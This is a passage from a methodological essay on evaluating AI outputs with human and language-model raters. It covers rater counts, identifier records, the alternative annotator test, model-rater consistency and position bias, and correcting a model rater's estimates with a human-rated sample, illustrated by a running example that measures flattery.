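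The habit also confuses the number of votes per item with the number of raters in the study. A team can use many raters without having each one rate every item. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) had more than 1,900 people compare anonymous speech systems in ten Indian languages, each hearing 150 randomly selected sentences. They then checked how much of the data was needed to reproduce the full ranking almost exactly (a rank correlation of at least 0.95). About 100 raters were enough for seven systems and about 200 for five. With 200 raters, each ranking needed roughly 1,000 sentences.

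Ranking fewer systems took more raters, perhaps because of the threshold. Swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.96 among seven systems but to 0.90 among five. The order also stabilised before the scores did. At those sizes, the confidence intervals were still 17 to 21 points wide on average, while the second and third systems in the full ranking were only about five points apart.

Studies often can't add raters because there is no money for them or because no more exist. Comparisons in GDPval took experts more than an hour each, and a hospital may have only three specialists in a rare disease. Training each extra rater also takes time. Suppose it takes as long as casting 30 votes per arm. Five raters who train and then judge 60 prompts each take as much time in total as casting 450 votes per arm. In the same total time, ten raters could train and judge only 15 prompts each,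 and if they all judged the same 15, the standard error would be 0.148 instead of 0.099.

A shortage of specialists is a good reason to run a small study, but it doesn't make the result more general. A team with three specialists can limit its conclusion to those three, as Hillis and Schartz advise, and give them partly different prompts. It can also calculate beforehand the smallest difference the study could reliably detect. If that is 0.8 points and nobody expects a difference of more than 0.3, the specialists' time is better spent on something else. Afterwards, the team should report a confidence interval, because a study this small could easily find "no significant difference" when there is one that matters.

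### Which identifiers to keep

All of these calculations require knowing which votes came from the same person. Pandita and colleagues report that public datasets often omit this information, which is why they had so few datasets to work with. Many teams publish only the majority label, and others publish the individual votes without rater IDs.

Each rater needs a code that stays the same across every item, arm, axis and session. The record of each vote should contain:

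- the rater's code
- the prompt, the answer and the arm
- the axis and the vote itself, before any discussion or averaging
- the batch or session, and the position in which the rater saw the answer

Each vote should be recorded with a code for the rater who cast it. Columns headed "Rater 1", "Rater 2" and "Rater 3" are not enough if they hold votes from different people on different items, because an analyst who treated each column as one person would get a meaningless estimate of the rater variance. The codes should be random rather than names or account numbers from a recruitment platform, so that the team can publish them without revealing who the raters were. If the team plans to compare groups of raters, it also needs to record each person's group, in categories broad enough that nobody can be identified. Raters who return for a later study should keep their old codes, because their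 votes in both studies will reflect the same habits.

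## Can language models replace some of the raters?

A language model can read thousands of answers that no team could afford to show to people. In *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), three model raters scored how far other models' descriptions of alien creatures departed from life on Earth. They made about 7,200 judgments, each with ten labels. A judgment took about 16 seconds on average, and many ran at once. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that model raters also don't get tired.

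Calderon and colleagues don't think this is enough to justify using a model as a rater. They argue that a team should first compare the model with people on a modest set of items. Those people should vote blind. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal expert and two students checked 323 of a model rater's decisions without seeing its verdicts or which model had written each answer. The model rater was stricter than they were by about half a point on average. The items should also be held out, meaning nobody has used them to write the model rater's instructions.

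### The alternative annotator test

Agreement of 80% with people may be good or bad, depending on how well people agree with one another. The alternative annotator test therefore asks whether the model matches a group of raters about as well as one of its own members does. It needs at least three people. With the flattery study's five raters and 100 of its answers, it would go like this:

1. Leave out rater 1 and keep the votes of the other four.
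2. For each answer, find the share of those four who voted the same way as rater 1, and the share who voted the same way as the model.
3. Count the answers on which the model matched the four at least as well as rater 1 did, and those on which rater 1 matched them at least as well as the model did. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from rater 1's total, because people cost more than models, and test whether the model's total is significantly higher than what remains.
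5. Repeat this for each rater, correct for the number of tests, and count how many raters the model beat. It passes if it beat at least half.

The test in the fourth step uses

$$t = \frac{(\rho_h - \rho_f) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\rho_h$ and $\rho_f$ are the shares of answers counted for the rater and the model, ε is the allowance, *n* is the number of answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the two, answer by answer. A strongly negative *t* favours the model.

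Suppose rater 1 and the model tie on 80 answers, rater 1 does better on 12 and the model does better on 8. Then $\rho_h$ is 0.92 and $\rho_f$ is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.1, *t* is −1.3 and the model doesn't beat rater 1 (p = 0.09). With an allowance of 0.2, *t* is −3.6 and the model beats rater 1 (p = 0.0003), although it matched the other raters slightly less well than rater 1 did.

A model therefore "beats" a rater if it is good enough for the price. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, so a model can fall further short of an expert and still pass. That makes sense for a budget, but it is an odd rule for medical answers, where the team pays experts for their extra accuracy.

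The team also reports the average of $\rho_f$ as a score for comparing model raters. This score is easy to misread because it includes ties. In the example, it would be 0.88 for rater 1, but the model did strictly better on only 8% of answers.

### Which models pass

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten sets of human ratings. At least one model passed with at least one prompting method on every set except MT-Bench, in which experts compare two models' conversations with a user. Most models needed no more than 100 items to pass with an allowance of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1.

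Results also varied within a single dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support for queer teenagers, all of them did well at judging sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine qualities. A team should therefore run the test separately for each axis.

The number of human raters also matters. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) used three graduate students and 50 items per task. One model rater beat all three students and another beat two. Both passed, but with only three students, the second would have failed if it had lost to one more.

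Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets a perfect score on the test if it always gives the majority vote. The test therefore rewards a model for sharing the group's mistakes. If all five raters in the flattery study overlooked flattery that sounded like technical feedback, a model that also overlooked it would look like an excellent replacement.

### When raters judge different items

The test works best when the same people judge every item, which is rare in large studies. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that works without records of who cast which vote. It repeatedly resamples the items, picks three human votes for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three votes with the model's and recalculates. The model passes if the test can rule out, at the 5% level, that the swap increases disagreement by more than a tenth.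 For example, if alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 sets of ratings. With their default prompt, 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. When each model used whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best, 95 passed. Some of that increase is probably luck, because trying several methods gives more chances to pass.

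The results depended heavily on the task. Every text model passed on restaurant reviews but none did on persuasiveness. On a set of ratings about loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly (0.90), but agreement was at most 0.61 when a model's vote replaced one person's.

One dataset, of photographs, had known answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works where people are usually right, but it doesn't show what happens where people make the same mistake.

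The test also becomes too easy when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that voted at random began to pass once alpha among people fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2, but most of their sets of preferences between generated images, videos or speech clips were below that. When agreement is this low, a pass mostly means that one more noisy vote does little harm.

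### Too few items with two human votes

Omar and colleagues' test still needs three human votes on each item. Many teams have two votes on a few items and one on the rest, which gives them a poor estimate of how well people agree.

In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 87.8% of them, then worked mostly on separate claims. GPT-5.2 matched the first person on 82.4% of claims and the second on 94.1%. The first person may have been more lenient or had harder claims. The 49 shared claims are too few to show whether GPT-5.2 was as good as a person, because the 95% confidence interval for human agreement runs from about 76% to 94%. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (2025) describes a case with even less data, only 25 human-rated samples per model.

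A team can easily make the wrong decision when few items have two human votes. Suppose people really agree with one another 85% of the time, and a model agrees with them 78% of the time. The team can measure the model's agreement rate with little error, because this takes only one human vote per item. If 25 items have two human votes, there is a 16% chance that the measured human agreement will be 78% or lower, which would make the model look at least as good as a person. With 100 such items, the chance falls to about 4%. A team with a fixed number of human votes should therefore use some of them as second votes, even though each one leaves another item without a human vote.

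### What high agreement can hide

A model rater can have high agreement with human raters because almost every item deserves the same label. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a model rater called all 105 descriptions it judged faithful. It therefore agreed with the researchers on 102 of them and missed the three that were unfaithful.

A model rater can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still make its mistakes on different items. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a model rater classified how models responded when users disagreed with them. On one question with four possible answers, its kappa with an expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two experts. The paper takes this as a sign that the categories were hard for everyone. But where the two experts agreed, the model rater matched them only 44.9% of the time, so it probably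 had some difficulties that they did not. Its match rate rose to 85.2% when the paper merged the four categories into two. A team should therefore check a model rater separately on the items on which people agree.

A model may also give different verdicts when it rates the same item again. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three models as raters three times each, with the same instructions and settings. On MT-Bench, the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha between its runs was 0.56, compared with 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B.

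Turning off the randomness in a model's output makes it repeat itself, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier also had the models check whether summaries were consistent with the articles they summarised. The table shows accuracy, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries:

| Model rater | One run | Majority of three runs | Randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|
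| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Taking a majority of three runs helped a little, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

The rating scale can also affect how well models agree with human raters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions, so they could make fine distinctions even on the shortest scale. Average human and model scores agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied with the task. Models' judgments changed most between scales on open-ended tasks, such as rating summaries. The models ran with randomness on, so some of those changes may have been the run-to-run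 variation that Haldar and Hockenmaier found. A team that validates a model rater on one scale shouldn't assume the result holds for another.

### Consistent and wrong

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model raters on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments with randomness off. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 between repeated runs. It also had the strongest position bias, choosing the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, whose labels reflect which answer is objectively correct, its kappa was only 0.289. Norman and colleagues advise teams to measure consistency and position bias together, because a rater that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent.

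Models that did well on one benchmark also didn't always do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench rankings are fragile because all 21 kappas were between 0.376 and 0.511. On JudgeBench the kappas ranged from 0.271 to 0.875, so it shows much more clearly which raters can recognise a correct answer.

On MT-Bench, language models that agreed with people about 85% of the time had kappas of only about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but if the three verdicts were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. More likely, the 85% figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, the models were good at picking the winner but poor at recognising ties.

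### Why several models aren't several people

Adding more model raters may not help much, because they can make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine models did.

*AlienBench* used three language models as raters, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and checked them against one another. Their alpha for the total score was 0.913. To find out whether the results depended on one rater, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen ranked the ten models under test by one rater's scores and compared that ranking with the one from the other two raters. Comparing each rater with the full panel would have raised the correlation, because the rater's own scores would have been on both sides.

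| Rater on its own | Correlation with the other two raters' ranking |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.99 |

The target, set in advance, was 0.9. According to the paper's main text, all three raters reached it, but the appendix correctly lists Claude as just missing it. The miss hardly matters, since rankings of ten models are noisy. Alpha was high for the total, but the raters agreed much less on one component, whether a creature's senses were unusual (0.422).

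This check used no human labels. It shows that one of the raters could probably have produced much the same ranking alone, but not that people would have agreed with that ranking. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge that the raters may agree because they were trained on overlapping text. To find out whether people would agree too, someone would have to give them the same rules and a sample of the descriptions.

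### Models on everything, people on a sample

A team can have a model vote on every answer and people vote on a random sample, then use the people's votes to correct the model's total.

Suppose the flattery team has 2,000 answers from the fine-tuned assistant. A model rater calls 560 of them (28%) flattering. The human raters, who can't see its votes, judge a random 200:

| | People: flattering | People: plain | Total |
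|---|---|---|---|
| Model: flattering | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Model: plain | 8 | 132 | 140 |

People confirmed 40 of the 60 answers that the model had flagged, and found flattery in 8 of the 140 that it had passed. Applying those rates to all 2,000 answers gives

$$560 \times \frac{40}{60} + 1440 \times \frac{8}{140} \approx 456$$

or 22.8%. The standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. The model's uncorrected 28% has a standard error of only 1.0, but that measures how precisely the team knows the model's opinion, and here the model sees too much flattery.

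With the 200 human judgments alone, the estimate would be 24%, with a standard error of 3.0 points. To reduce the standard error to 2.3 points without the model, the team would need people to judge about 340 answers. The 2,000 model votes therefore save about 140 human judgments, which is useful but far from replacing the panel. A more accurate model would save more, and one whose votes were unrelated to people's would save none.

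The correction has to be made separately for each arm. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, found that its model rater was too generous but argued that comparisons between systems were unaffected because the same rater had scored them all. That holds only if the rater is equally generous to every system, but the human check covered just one of them. It is risky to assume equal errors, because model raters can favour their own answers, and GDPval's grader agreed less with experts when rating stronger models from its own developer.

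Suppose the model rater also flags 28% of the answers from the arm with the new system prompt. People find flattery in 54 of 60 flagged answers and 14 of 140 unflagged ones. The corrected rate is 32.4%, almost ten points higher than for fine-tuning, although the model rater flagged the same share of answers in both arms.

Human raters may use their time better if they judge a larger share of the doubtful responses, as long as the team then weights the doubtful and other responses by their shares of the full set. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), two model raters judged 3,000 responses, and one of the researchers labelled all 252 on which they disagreed and a sample of 252 on which they agreed. After weighting, the researcher's labels matched those of DeepSeek, one of the two model raters, 91.4% of the time. Counting the two groups equally would have given about 77%.

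In this study, skipping the second group and showing people only the responses on which the models disagreed would have missed more than half of DeepSeek's mismatches with the researcher. The models agreed with each other on nearly 92% of all the responses, and they differed from the researcher on about 6% of those.
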